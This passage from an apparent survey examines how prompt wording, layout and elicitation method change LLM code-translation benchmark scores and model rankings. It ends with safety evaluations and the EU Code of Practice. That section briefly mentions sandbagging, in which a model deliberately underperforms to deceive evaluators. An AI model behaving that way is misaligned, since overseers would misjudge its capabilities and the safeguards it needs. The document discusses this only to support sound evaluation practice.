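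The measured effect of summarising first depends on the baseline. For GPT-4o, the summary prompt scores 66 points higher than the direct prompt but 11.6 points lower than the one-example prompt. The gain must come largely from GPT-4o writing its answer in a form the tests accept, and the loss is measured between a prompt that shows the required format and one that apparently does not, so neither number measures how much a summary helps the model understand a program. A fair test would put the same example in the prompts with and without the summary step.

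For o1-mini, the same two comparisons give a gain of 1.4 points and a loss of 70.4 points. Summarising first fixed almost none of its format errors, although it fixed most of GPT-4o's. Hidden reasoning did not help, probably because the source program does not show what the tests expect.

Guoqing Wang and colleagues conclude that a prompt's specific wording has minimal impact on these models. Their Java-to-Python results support this, but a jump from zero to 77.6% does not, unless "wording" excludes everything that tells the model what form the answer should take. They also write that, for Python-to-Java translation, summarising first does worse than the simple prompt, which is true only if "the simple prompt" means the version with an example.

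The study uses "computational accuracy" to mean the proportion of test cases passed, whereas most studies count the programs that pass every test. Here, a translation that passes nine of ten tests earns 0.9 instead of zero, so the study's scores may be higher than the usual measure would give.

### Comparing models with and without reasoning

*EffiReasonTrans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 86% with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning, to 92% with DeepSeek-R1, while the time to produce an answer increased by 540%.

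The figures come from the paper's one-sentence description of its own preliminary experiments on the cleaned TransCoder set. They compare two models rather than two prompts, and R1 went through additional training, so the six points cannot be credited to the reasoning text alone. The 540% increase means each answer took more than six times as long.

*TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,000 translation tasks with a direct prompt. Claude 4 passed 93.4% of tasks without its thinking mode and 95.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model passed only 72.7%, compared with 91.9% for its chat model. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 62.5%, while CodeLlama 7B, a much older and smaller model, passed 75.5%. Something other than translation ability, such as the form of the output, probably lowered some of these scores.

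The same study found that examples still help. Adding two efficient translations to the prompt raised scores from 89.5% to 93.9% for GPT-4o, from 91.9% to 94.4% for DeepSeek's chat model, and from 93.4% to 94.3% for Claude 4. Telling the models to write efficient code without giving examples slightly lowered all three scores.

Some models let the user choose how much they reason, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning within a single model. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that low, medium and high reasoning effort in OpenAI's o3-mini made minimal difference to the correctness of its solutions. Even low effort includes some reasoning, so this does not show what happens without any.

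No published study appears to isolate the effect of explain-first prompting on the frontier models of late 2026. The closest result is GPT-5's gain of two functions in Ramadan and colleagues' APL experiment. Kowalczuk and colleagues published a comparison of prompts in September 2026, but they tested small open models from earlier years.

Yin and colleagues varied the prompt on recent reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1. When they added advice based on the patterns they had found, such as avoiding repeated loops between designing a solution and recalling facts, average pass@1 rose. The prompt can therefore still affect such models. However, the advice concerns how to reason, and the average covers code generation and debugging as well as translation.

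### Why old benchmarks can no longer show much

In August 2026, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues) compared 11 translation systems but did not vary the prompt for a fixed model. The closest comparison is between GPT-3.5 alone and UniTrans using GPT-3.5. UniTrans has the model generate tests, use them while translating, and repair programs that fail. It beat GPT-3.5 alone by 1.13 points on one set of short functions and 1.57 points on another.

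These small gains partly reflect a ceiling effect, in which scores are already so close to the maximum that they have little room to improve. On the first set, GPT-3.5 already scored 93.23%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, scored 92.86%. Because the set barely separates these two models, it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a prompt.

An explanation that fixes one in five failures would add 7.5 points to a direct-prompt score of 62.5%, which was GPT-3.5's average in Tang and colleagues' main experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 99.25% from C++ to Python, so it would gain only 0.15 points, less than one of the benchmark's 400 functions.

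Memorised solutions could also raise scores to near 100%. To check this, Fan and colleagues collected 50 C++ programs for problems published after the models' training data ended. GPT-3.5 still translated 94% of them into Python. The sample is small, so each program counts for two percentage points, but the result suggests that many short C++ programs are simply easy to translate.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 76.33% from Python to C++, so not every direction is near the maximum score. C++ requires types that Python code often leaves out, so the model has to guess them. In one of the study's examples, a translation from JavaScript to C#, the model used arrays where the tests required lists. About 35% of the method-level failures the researchers examined had a function signature that did not match the tests. Stating the signature in the prompt could prevent many such failures, as it seems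 to have done in the APL experiment.

Models have much more room to improve on whole classes. On a benchmark of 94 classes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 22.87%, although 83.51% of its translations compiled. UniTrans reached 24.82%, six points above GPT-3.5 alone. This gain is much larger in points than the gain on short functions, but it removes only about 7% of GPT-3.5's failures, compared with about 16% on short functions.

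### Where translation stands in late 2026

Current systems usually translate in a loop. An agent is a model that can take actions such as editing files and running programs, and its scaffold is the software that provides those tools, returns the results and ends the loop. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 200 small C programs. For each program, a model had up to six attempts to produce Rust code that compiled and passed all the tests. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 89.9% of programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 90%.

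These figures are not comparable with pass@1, because the number of attempts can greatly affect the success rate. If each attempt had an independent 32% chance of success, at least one of six attempts would succeed about 90% of the time (1 − 0.68⁶ ≈ 0.90). This is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent and error messages improve later ones. The two leading results also used different scaffolds, with Claude running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and GLM-5.2 in the researchers' framework.

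More elaborate systems can translate larger projects. In *ForTress*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to translate 105,631 lines of scientific Fortran into Python. The translated programs' output matched that of the originals bit for bit on every test the researchers ran. The model wrote translation rules, which ordinary software applied to the code, and revised the rules when tests failed.

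Without such a system, translating a whole repository remains difficult. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) gives agents 20 migrations of real software, including SQLite and zlib. In August 2026, agents scored 31.4 on replacing build tools but 5.6 on rewriting a project in another language. In 252 runs, the agent completed the migration but broke the program's behaviour. In another 30, it preserved the behaviour by not doing the migration. An evaluation based only on tests would have counted those 30 runs as successes.

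Surana and Srinivasan (2026), in *f2x50*, explain why short functions are a poor guide to translating whole repositories. A repository has modules that depend on each other, shared data and its own build process, all of which have to keep working together. Their benchmark contains 50 Fortran repositories with 6.57 million lines of code and 561 checks. When they ran the checks on Python translations from an earlier study, 436 matched the original, 74 did not, and 51 produced errors. The success rate was 78%, or 85% excluding errors.

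### Feedback in place of the prompt

Feedback can supply much of the information in a careful prompt. In the Python-to-Java test, GPT-4o needed an example to learn that it should write a function instead of a class. An agent that can compile its code against the tests could learn this from the error message. A failed test can also show that the model misread the source, a mistake that an explanation is supposed to prevent. This may be why repair closed most of the gap between the prompts in Saha and colleagues' study.

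Guoqing Wang and colleagues tested a method that returns error messages and failed tests to the model so it can repair its translation. With this feedback, o1-mini scored 97.8% on Java-to-Python translation. Without it, o1-mini scored 95.6%, almost the same as with the one-example prompt. But the feedback came from the same tests that determined the score, so the model had help that a user without tests would not have.

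Incorrect feedback can make translations worse. UniTrans relies on model-generated tests, and a manual check found that these did not always represent the original program accurately. On Java-to-Python translation, o1-mini scored 90.8% with UniTrans, 3.5 points lower than with the direct prompt. It also took 78.5 seconds per translation instead of 6.5.

Even accurate tests miss errors if they do not cover the right inputs. Fortran's `ANINT` function rounds 2.5 to 3, while NumPy's `round` function in Python gives 2. Both round 1.5 and 2.25 to 2, so a test using only those inputs would not reveal the difference. Dai and colleagues gave two Claude models 50 code fragments containing `ANINT` or a related function. On average, Opus 4.6 mistranslated 46.5 of them and the newer Opus 5.5 mistranslated 34.5.

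Dai and colleagues point out that a model can fail to apply a prompt note about `ANINT` during a long translation. ForTress instead stores the correction as a rule that ordinary code applies every time. The researchers also used Lean, a proof-checking language, to verify that some rules, including a corrected version of this one, preserve the modelled behaviour for every input they cover.

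## Changes of wording, language and layout that leave the task the same

Most of the prompts discussed so far differ in what they give the model or ask it to do. An explain-first prompt adds a step, while a worked example, a method signature or a failed test adds information. An evaluator can also change a prompt without changing the task, by rewording the request, writing it in another human language or laying out the same text differently. Ideally, such changes would not affect the score.

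It is not always clear whether a change to the prompt leaves the task the same. "Translate this Python program to R" and "Can you rewrite this Python code in R?" ask for the same thing. Adding the first line of the R function changes the task, because the model no longer has to guess the function's name and arguments. *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation* (2024) reports that this addition greatly improves results. A role such as "You are a programmer" falls somewhere in between, because it adds no information about the program but may change how the model answers.

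### Rewording a translation request

*CodeTransOcean* (2023), a collection of code-translation datasets, includes a direct test of prompt wording. GPT-3.5 translated 350 programs from seven languages into Python and was scored on the share of its translations that ran and gave the expected output. Every prompt included an instruction to return only the translated code.

| Request | Correct translations (%) |
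|---|---|
| Plain: "Translate [source language] to [target language]" | 48.6 |
| Polite: "Please translate the following…" | 47.7 |
| Polite: "Can you rewrite this…?" | 47.7 |
| With a statement that the Python code can run | 44.0 |
| With an assigned role (four versions) | 40.9 to 43.4 |

Each polite version scored three programs lower than the plain request. Changing the temperature shifted the plain request's score by the same amount, so there is no sign that politeness matters.

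The role prompts lost between 18 and 27 programs, which is harder to dismiss. The paper suggests that more elaborate prompts confuse the model. But most of the role prompts also reworded the request itself, and they may have led the model to add more text around the code, as a longer prompt with a role did in Macedo and colleagues' study. So we can't tell from these results whether the roles made the translations worse or the output less usable.

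Kowalczuk and colleagues write that small wording changes rarely matter as long as the meaning stays the same. The polite prompts support this, but their own experiment does not test it, because none of their four prompts is a simple paraphrase of another. Which of the four worked best depended on the model. Asking for a marked code block helped three models slightly but lowered the smallest model's score from 6.1% to 3.8%.

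### English and Arabic prompts

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Translation* (Aljagthami, Banabila and colleagues, 2025) compared English prompts with Arabic ones, and concise requests with detailed specifications. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 translated 24 functions between C++, Java, Python and C#. English prompts scored about 13–15% higher than Arabic ones on CodeBLEU, though the paper does not specify whether this is a relative gain or a difference in points. Detailed prompts beat concise ones across models and programming-language pairs.

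The researchers scored the translations only with BLEU and CodeBLEU and did not run any of them, so the study does not show that either change produced more working programs.

The detailed prompt is also more than a rewording. It lists ten requirements, such as keeping the source's variable names, comments and function structure. The reference translations in this dataset often look like the source, and in an earlier study, copying a Java program unchanged scored 77 BLEU against the C# reference. An instruction to stay close to the source can therefore raise the score without correcting any errors.

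Switching the request from English to Arabic is closer to a pure change of wording, but the same problem applies. For example, a model that reads an Arabic request may write its comments in Arabic, which would lower the similarity score without affecting what the program does. Testing the translated programs would show whether the language of the request affects correctness.

### Layout and wording in code generation

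Research on writing programs from English descriptions gives better evidence, because it often runs tests on the programs. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, put the same content into four layouts: plain text, Markdown with headings, and the data formats YAML and JSON. The table shows the lowest and highest pass@1 across these layouts for four OpenAI models on HumanEval's 164 problems.

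| Model | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.2 (plain text) | 59.8 (JSON) |
| GPT-3.5, longer context | 37.2 (plain text) | 57.9 (JSON) |
| GPT-4-32k | 22.0 (JSON) | 76.2 (plain text) |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 82.9 (plain text) | 86.6 (Markdown) |

JSON was the best layout for both versions of GPT-3.5 and the worst for GPT-4-32k. When He and colleagues read GPT-4-32k's outputs, they found that it usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing any code, so no extraction method could have recovered a program from those outputs. The prompt did change what the model produced, but its score of 22.0% is a poor measure of how well it can program.

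For GPT-4-1106-preview, the newest of the four models, the best and worst layouts differed by 3.7 points, or six problems, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The p-value implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a true difference of anywhere from about −1 to 8 points would fit the data. However, He and colleagues chose the best and worst layouts after seeing the scores, which tends to exaggerate the gap. The result supports the view that newer models are less sensitive to layout, but 164 problems are too few to rule out an effect of several points.

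The same paper reports large effects of layout on code translation. It measures them with BLEU, even for a dataset that comes with tests, so the results don't show how many translations worked. The abstract says that GPT-3.5's performance varied by up to 40% in a translation task, but the largest gap for GPT-3.5 in the main results is from 66.5 to 78.4 BLEU, a relative difference of 18%.

Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, used an automated search to develop rules for rewriting programming problem statements to help models solve them. One rule replaces mathematical symbols with words, so that "1 ≤ n" becomes "n is at least 1". The rules may restate or reorder information, or spell out what the statement already implies, but they may not add facts or hints. With rewritten statements, models solved up to 21.6% of the problems they had previously failed on one benchmark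 and 13.8% on another.

Some of these successes would have come from any second attempt. Giving the model the result of a failed test instead of a reworded statement fixed at most 7.9% and 5.9% of failures, which suggests that rewording did more than provide another try. A better control would repeat the original statement. The researchers reworded only the statements that had failed, so the success rates for rewording do not account for problems that the new wording might have broken.

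These results probably overstate how much wording matters in translation. In code generation, the English description is the specification, so an awkward sentence can obscure what the program should do. When a translation prompt includes the source program, that program specifies the behaviour, and rewording a one-line request doesn't change the specification. Description-only translation is more like code generation in this respect.

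### How FormatSpread samples layouts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, developed a method called FormatSpread to measure the effect of small layout choices. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label, a separator and a space for text. These two layouts are equivalent:

```
Passage: <text>
Answer: <text>
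```

```
PASSAGE: <text> || ANSWER: <text>
```

A set of rules, called a grammar, defines which layouts count as equivalent. Capitalization, separators, spacing and the numbering of answer options can change, but the words of the labels stay the same. Further restrictions exclude combinations a person would be unlikely to write.

FormatSpread draws a random sample of layouts from the grammar. Testing each one on the full dataset would take a lot of compute, so the method tests them on small batches of examples and updates its estimate of a layout's accuracy after each batch. It uses half of its tests to search for the best layout, testing promising ones more, and the other half to search for the worst. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the two.

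Sclar and colleagues report a spread as large as 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, they sampled 320 layouts across 53 tasks and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. These figures describe models from 2023 on multiple-choice and classification tasks, so they are not estimates for code translation today. The spread is the gap between the best and worst layouts, so testing more layouts can only widen it, and a typical change of layout has a smaller effect.

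A layout that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model led by at least two points with one layout, switching to another layout put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, tested 21 models on four classification datasets and also found that the best layouts did not carry over reliably, even between models from the same family.

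### One word or one character

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of instructions instead of their layout. GPT-3.5 wrote paraphrases for 25 tasks. The researchers checked these by hand and kept about 240 per task in one benchmark and 175 in another. They also used existing human-written paraphrases for 14 more tasks. The study covers about 6.5 million answers from 20 models.

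Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, at least two paraphrases produced model rankings that disagreed more often than they agreed. The researchers chose these pairs of paraphrases from many possible ones and tested each paraphrase on only 100 examples, so chance contributes to the most extreme cases. Still, the paraphrases led to statistically significant differences in performance on 21 of the 25 tasks.

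Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?".

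GPT-4o's gap of more than 45 points comes mainly from its low score with one separator, the question mark. The model's mean score across all separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so most separators must have produced fairly similar scores. Su and colleagues found that a new line, the separator most people would use, worked well across the open models. Naming the separator in the prompt also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points.

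### Whether the scoring causes the differences

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, conventional scoring compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed answer options. As an alternative, they let the model write an answer and had another language model judge whether it matched the correct one.

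On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is a serious objection to the FormatSpread figures, because Sclar and colleagues' main results also compare the probabilities of fixed options. It also applies to Mizrahi and colleagues' results, since they used exact text matching for most of their tasks. However, Hua and colleagues both used a judge that is more tolerant than the conventional method and let the model write its answer freely, and the second change may itself make performance more stable.

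The objection is weaker when tests decide the score, because any program that gives the right outputs passes. Hua and colleagues' results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, are the closest comparison. Conventional scoring for MATH already treats equivalent expressions, such as two ways of writing the same fraction, as the same answer. This scoring gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with an average correlation of 0.96 for each. If the same holds for code translation, rewording a prompt should have little effect on the average score once the evaluator can extract the program reliably.

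A code-translation benchmark can still score outputs rigidly if it extracts code strictly or uses tests that expect a particular form, as in Guoqing Wang and colleagues' Python-to-Java experiment. Extracting code more tolerantly and stating the function signature would remove much of the resulting sensitivity to the prompt.

Fixing scoring errors would not remove every effect, because GPT-4-32k's missing programs and translations that give wrong outputs are real failures. Small differences may also matter more in code than in a multiple-choice answer, since one wrong loop boundary can make a whole program fail. The 20-point gap between layouts for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval could come from scoring errors or from real differences in the code, because He and colleagues explain only GPT-4-32k's low score.

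### Stable averages and changing answers

A model can get the same average score with two prompts even if it succeeds on different programs. Suppose a benchmark has 100 programs. With one wording, the model translates programs 1 to 80 correctly, and with another it translates programs 21 to 100 correctly. The score is 80% both times, but the result changes for 40 programs.

Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), finds that in language tasks, the same prompt wording commonly helps with some examples and hurts with others. In tests of four models from two families, a single prompt template was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results for individual examples, and on two of the tasks it accounted for more than 70%.

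Hua and colleagues' data also show that changing the prompt can change the verdict on individual questions, although the researchers emphasise stability. Human annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 27% of the questions, at least one prompt led to a different verdict from the others. The share was 32% for MATH, where the model rankings were very stable.

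Neither study includes code translation, but the results help explain why Songqiang Chen and colleagues solved more problems by splitting ten attempts between two prompts. Their prompts differed by a whole step. Splitting attempts between prompts that differ only in wording may also help, but less. To test this, an evaluator would have to compare results program by program and repeat one prompt unchanged as a control.

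Sadrieh also tried to reduce this variation through training. When a model trains on several wordings of the same instruction, the wordings often push its parameters in opposite directions. Two methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variation for individual examples in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more wordings without these methods raised average accuracy but did not reliably make answers to individual examples more consistent.

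## Why the prompt is a confound when models are compared

A prompt that raises one model's score may barely change another's or may lower it. A difference in scores can therefore come from the models, from the prompts, or from how well a particular prompt suits a particular model. The choice of prompt would not affect comparisons if every prompt raised or lowered all models' scores by the same amount.

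### The four inputs to a score

One way to write a benchmark score is

S(m, p, D, g)

where m is the model, p is the prompt, D is the set of problems and g is the scoring procedure, including code extraction and the tests. Settings such as temperature matter too, but the argument below treats them as fixed. People usually quote the score as if it depended only on m.

An input can change even when researchers think they have held it fixed. Tai and colleagues repeated Pan and colleagues' direct prompt on StarCoder, an open code model. The model translated 20.4% of the AVATAR programs correctly, compared with 13.1% in the earlier study. Tai and colleagues attributed the gap to randomness in the model's output, but chance would rarely produce a 7.3-point difference over 1,996 translations, so something in the set-up probably differed. The difference may have been in code extraction, since Tai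 and colleagues deleted opening lines that began with phrases such as "Here is".

When another language model grades the answers, its prompt is also part of g. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), five paraphrases of a prompt moved GPT-4o between first and third place among four models on a question-answering task. Code translation mostly avoids this problem, because tests decide the score.

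### Comparing models that had different prompts

Suppose model A runs with prompt p and model B with prompt q, on the same problems and with the same scoring. Leaving out D and g, the difference between their scores is

S(A, p) − S(B, q) = [S(A, q) − S(B, q)] + [S(A, p) − S(A, q)]

The first bracket compares the two models under the same prompt. The second is the effect of the new prompt on A and does not depend on B.

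Tai and colleagues make a comparison of this kind when they write that their best result for Open GPT4 8X7B beats all the open models in Pan and colleagues' study. Their model scored 42.4% with an explain-first prompt, while the best of the others, StarCoder, had scored 37.3% with a direct prompt. In Tai and colleagues' own run, StarCoder scored 36.3% with the direct prompt, which makes the lead 6.1 points:

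42.4 − 36.3 = (28.6 − 36.3) + (42.4 − 28.6) = −7.7 + 13.8 = 6.1

Open GPT4 8X7B is 7.7 points behind when both models get the direct prompt. Changing the prompt adds 13.8 points and puts it ahead.

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured how far unequal prompts can move a ranking. The study tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. When bge-large had its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Any model could reach first place, including the one that normally came last, when it had its best prompts and the others had their worst. Few evaluators would deliberately give rival models their worst prompts, but they can easily tune the prompt for their own model and leave the others with a default.

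### One shared prompt can still favour some models

Giving every model the same prompt removes this error, but the gap between the models can still depend on the prompt, because the same prompt can affect each model differently. Statisticians call this an interaction, and Tai and colleagues' results for three models show a large one. The table gives the percentage of successful translations.

| Model | CodeNet, direct | CodeNet, explain-first | Change | AVATAR, direct | AVATAR, explain-first | Change |
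|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open GPT4 8X7B | 28.6 | 42.4 | +13.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | +6.7 |
| StarCoder | 36.3 | 38.0 | +1.7 | 20.4 | 20.6 | +0.2 |
| CodeGen | 18.4 | 4.9 | −13.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 | −5.5 |

On CodeNet, StarCoder leads Open GPT4 8X7B by 7.7 points with the direct prompt and trails it by 4.4 points with the explain-first prompt. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two models' changes:

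(42.4 − 28.6) − (38.0 − 36.3) = 13.8 − 1.7 = 12.1 points

Changing the prompt widens the gap between Open GPT4 8X7B and CodeGen from 10.2 points to 37.5, though their order stays the same. The interaction is the difference between these gaps, 27.3 points. It would be zero if the prompt had affected both models equally.

The 12.1 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Each CodeNet score covers translations of 1,000 programs into four languages. Even if all four translations of a program always passed or failed together, the standard error of the interaction would be only about 3 points. The ranking also reverses on AVATAR, where StarCoder goes from 2.8 points ahead to 3.7 behind.

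The cause is less clear. The explain-first prompt also contains a worked example, so the models may differ in how well they use the example, the explanation or both. Tai and colleagues also chose this prompt from ten by testing only Open GPT4 8X7B, so it was more likely to suit that model than the other two. If they had started with StarCoder, they might have chosen a different prompt and found a different ranking. CodeGen's score may have fallen partly because its code wasn't extracted correctly, since the researchers removed only the most common kinds of extra text from the outputs.

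Other research also finds that prompt rankings differ between models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a result by Cao and colleagues that different models' rankings of the same prompts had an agreement score of only 0.238, where 1 means identical rankings. However, *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts on six models and found that the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. The interaction between prompt and model therefore mainly affects comparisons between models whose scores are close.

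### What freezing the prompt achieves

Kowalczuk and colleagues chose one prompt in a preliminary test and used it for all eight of their models, so that the comparison was "not confounded by prompt choice". But a shared prompt can still favor some models over others. Compared with the longer direct prompt, the chosen prompt slightly raised three models' scores but lowered Dolphin-Phi-2's by 2.3 points, or more than a third.

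The preliminary test covered only four of the eight models. The other four, including Codestral, ran only with the chosen prompt, so the study cannot show whether another prompt would have suited them better. Prompt effects of this size could reverse Mixtral's 0.4-point lead over Dolphin-Mistral, but not Codestral's lead of almost 29 points over the next model.

General benchmarks have the same problem. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard prompts of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, with four other prompting methods. On a test of medical calculations, OpenAI's o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt. With each model's best prompt, Claude led 35.3% to 34.7%.

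The standard prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. o3-mini, a reasoning model, does this anyway, while Claude was running without its reasoning mode. The 13-point gap therefore arose mostly because only one of the two models was reasoning under that prompt. Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks, including this one, but a 0.6-point lead is a tie when each score has a margin of error of about 3 points.

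### Three things a score can estimate

The right way to handle prompts depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Quantity | Who needs it | Prompt policy |
|---|---|---|
| Performance under a stated prompt | A team whose software always sends that prompt | Use exactly that prompt for every model |
| Average performance over plausible prompts | A company whose staff write their own requests | Define a set of prompts in advance and run all of them, or a random sample, on every model |
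| The best performance that prompting can elicit | A team that will tune its prompt, or an evaluator who needs to know what a determined user could achieve | Search for a good prompt separately for each model, with equal effort, and score it on new programs |

How prompts are chosen can decide which model scores higher. In Tai and colleagues' CodeNet results, StarCoder leads Open GPT4 8X7B when both models get the direct prompt, but Open GPT4 8X7B leads by 4.4 points when each model gets the better of the two prompts in the table above.

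Averaged over the two prompts, StarCoder is slightly ahead of Open GPT4 8X7B, at 37.2% against 35.5%. Adding a third prompt, which asks for a description and then a syntax tree, puts Open GPT4 8X7B ahead, at 36.9% against 35.2%. An average over plausible prompts therefore means little unless the evaluator chooses the prompts before seeing the scores and states which they are.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different measures for model developers and for people who build products with models. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses three measures based on their work: a model's average score over several prompts, its highest score, and a combined score.

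*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends scoring all models' outputs in the same way but standardising prompts only as strictly as the evaluation's goal requires. Evaluators can legitimately use different prompts for different models when the goal is to find each model's best performance. The comparison is flawed if they search harder for a good prompt for one model than for another, or present the result as a comparison under the same prompt.

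### Whether coping with the prompt is part of the ability

A defender of single-prompt benchmarks could reply that understanding a request is part of translating code. If CodeGen cannot follow an explain-first prompt, that is a real weakness, and a model that works only with chosen wording is less useful than one that works with any wording.

This is true, but it is a reason to test many prompts, because testing one prompt cannot show how well a model copes with variety. A low score with one prompt also does not show what went wrong. CodeGen translated 4.9% of the programs correctly with one prompt and 18.4% of the same programs with a plainer request. Someone choosing a model needs to know whether a low score comes from the prompt or from a missing ability, because replacing a bad prompt is much easier than adding a missing ability.

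A user's skill at prompting is not a property of the model. An engineer who knows to add an example and ask for an explanation will get better translations from Open GPT4 8X7B than a beginner who sends the direct prompt. A benchmark could measure what typical users achieve, but it would have to use the prompts those users write, because a researcher's single template is a poor substitute for them.

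### Choosing the best prompt on the test set

Searching for the best prompt can lead to the opposite error, a score that is too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 160 programs, and every prompt has the same true success rate of 60%. The standard error of each measured score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 160) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best-looking prompt would therefore score about

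60 + 1.87 × 3.9 ≈ 67%

The evaluator would report a seven-point gain from better prompting, even though all 20 prompts are equally good. This false gain is larger than the 5.6-point improvement that GPT-3.5 got from short explanations in Tang and colleagues' main experiment.

This example overstates the problem, because a model tends to fail on the same hard programs whichever prompt is used. If the scores from any two prompts had a correlation of 0.7, the expected inflation would fall to about four points.

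Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences. On average, the winner's measured score exceeds its true value by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. It is 1.16 for five prompts, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. If the scores of 20 prompts have a standard deviation of three points and half of the variance is real, the winner's score is about 2.8 points too high.

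Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* that the top-ranked prompt often changes by chance. They ran 20 prompts on five random samples from a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test, using three small open models. Even with 200 questions per sample, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only one to three of the five samples, depending on the model and the test. Clearly bad prompts were easy to identify, so a small trial can rule them out, but it cannot reliably pick the best of several good ones.

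Inflation distorts a comparison most when one model gets a longer search. If one developer tries 20 prompts and reports the best score, while a rival reports the score from the only prompt it tried, chance alone favours the developer with 20. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that most of the embedding models they tested had published scores above the median score across their prompts. They call selectively reporting a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report one that gives the result they want. They point out that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development.

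To avoid inflated scores, evaluators should choose the prompt on one set of programs and score the model on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Aali and colleagues tuned their prompts on separate data, but took each model's highest score across the prompting methods on the test itself, so their "best" scores are probably still slightly too high.

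A model's score on new programs is a fair estimate of how well it translates code with the chosen prompt. A better prompt may exist, so the score is only a lower bound on how well the model could do with the best prompt.

### Elicitation in safety evaluations

An underestimate can do more harm in a safety evaluation than in a ranking. AI developers test whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a weak prompt fails to elicit an ability, the developer may release the model without those safeguards, and someone else may then elicit the ability with a better prompt. Code translation provides a harmless illustration of how large the underestimate can be. GPT-4o's Python-to-Java score rose from zero to 77.6% once the prompt contained an example.

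The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, contains detailed commitments on elicitation. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and large-scale risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act.

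Under Appendix 3.2, developers who sign the Code commit to elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art. They must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives evaluators, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The methods listed include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding and more computation per answer. Developers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, as well as the conditions in which they expect people to use it. A single standard prompt would rarely meet these requirements.

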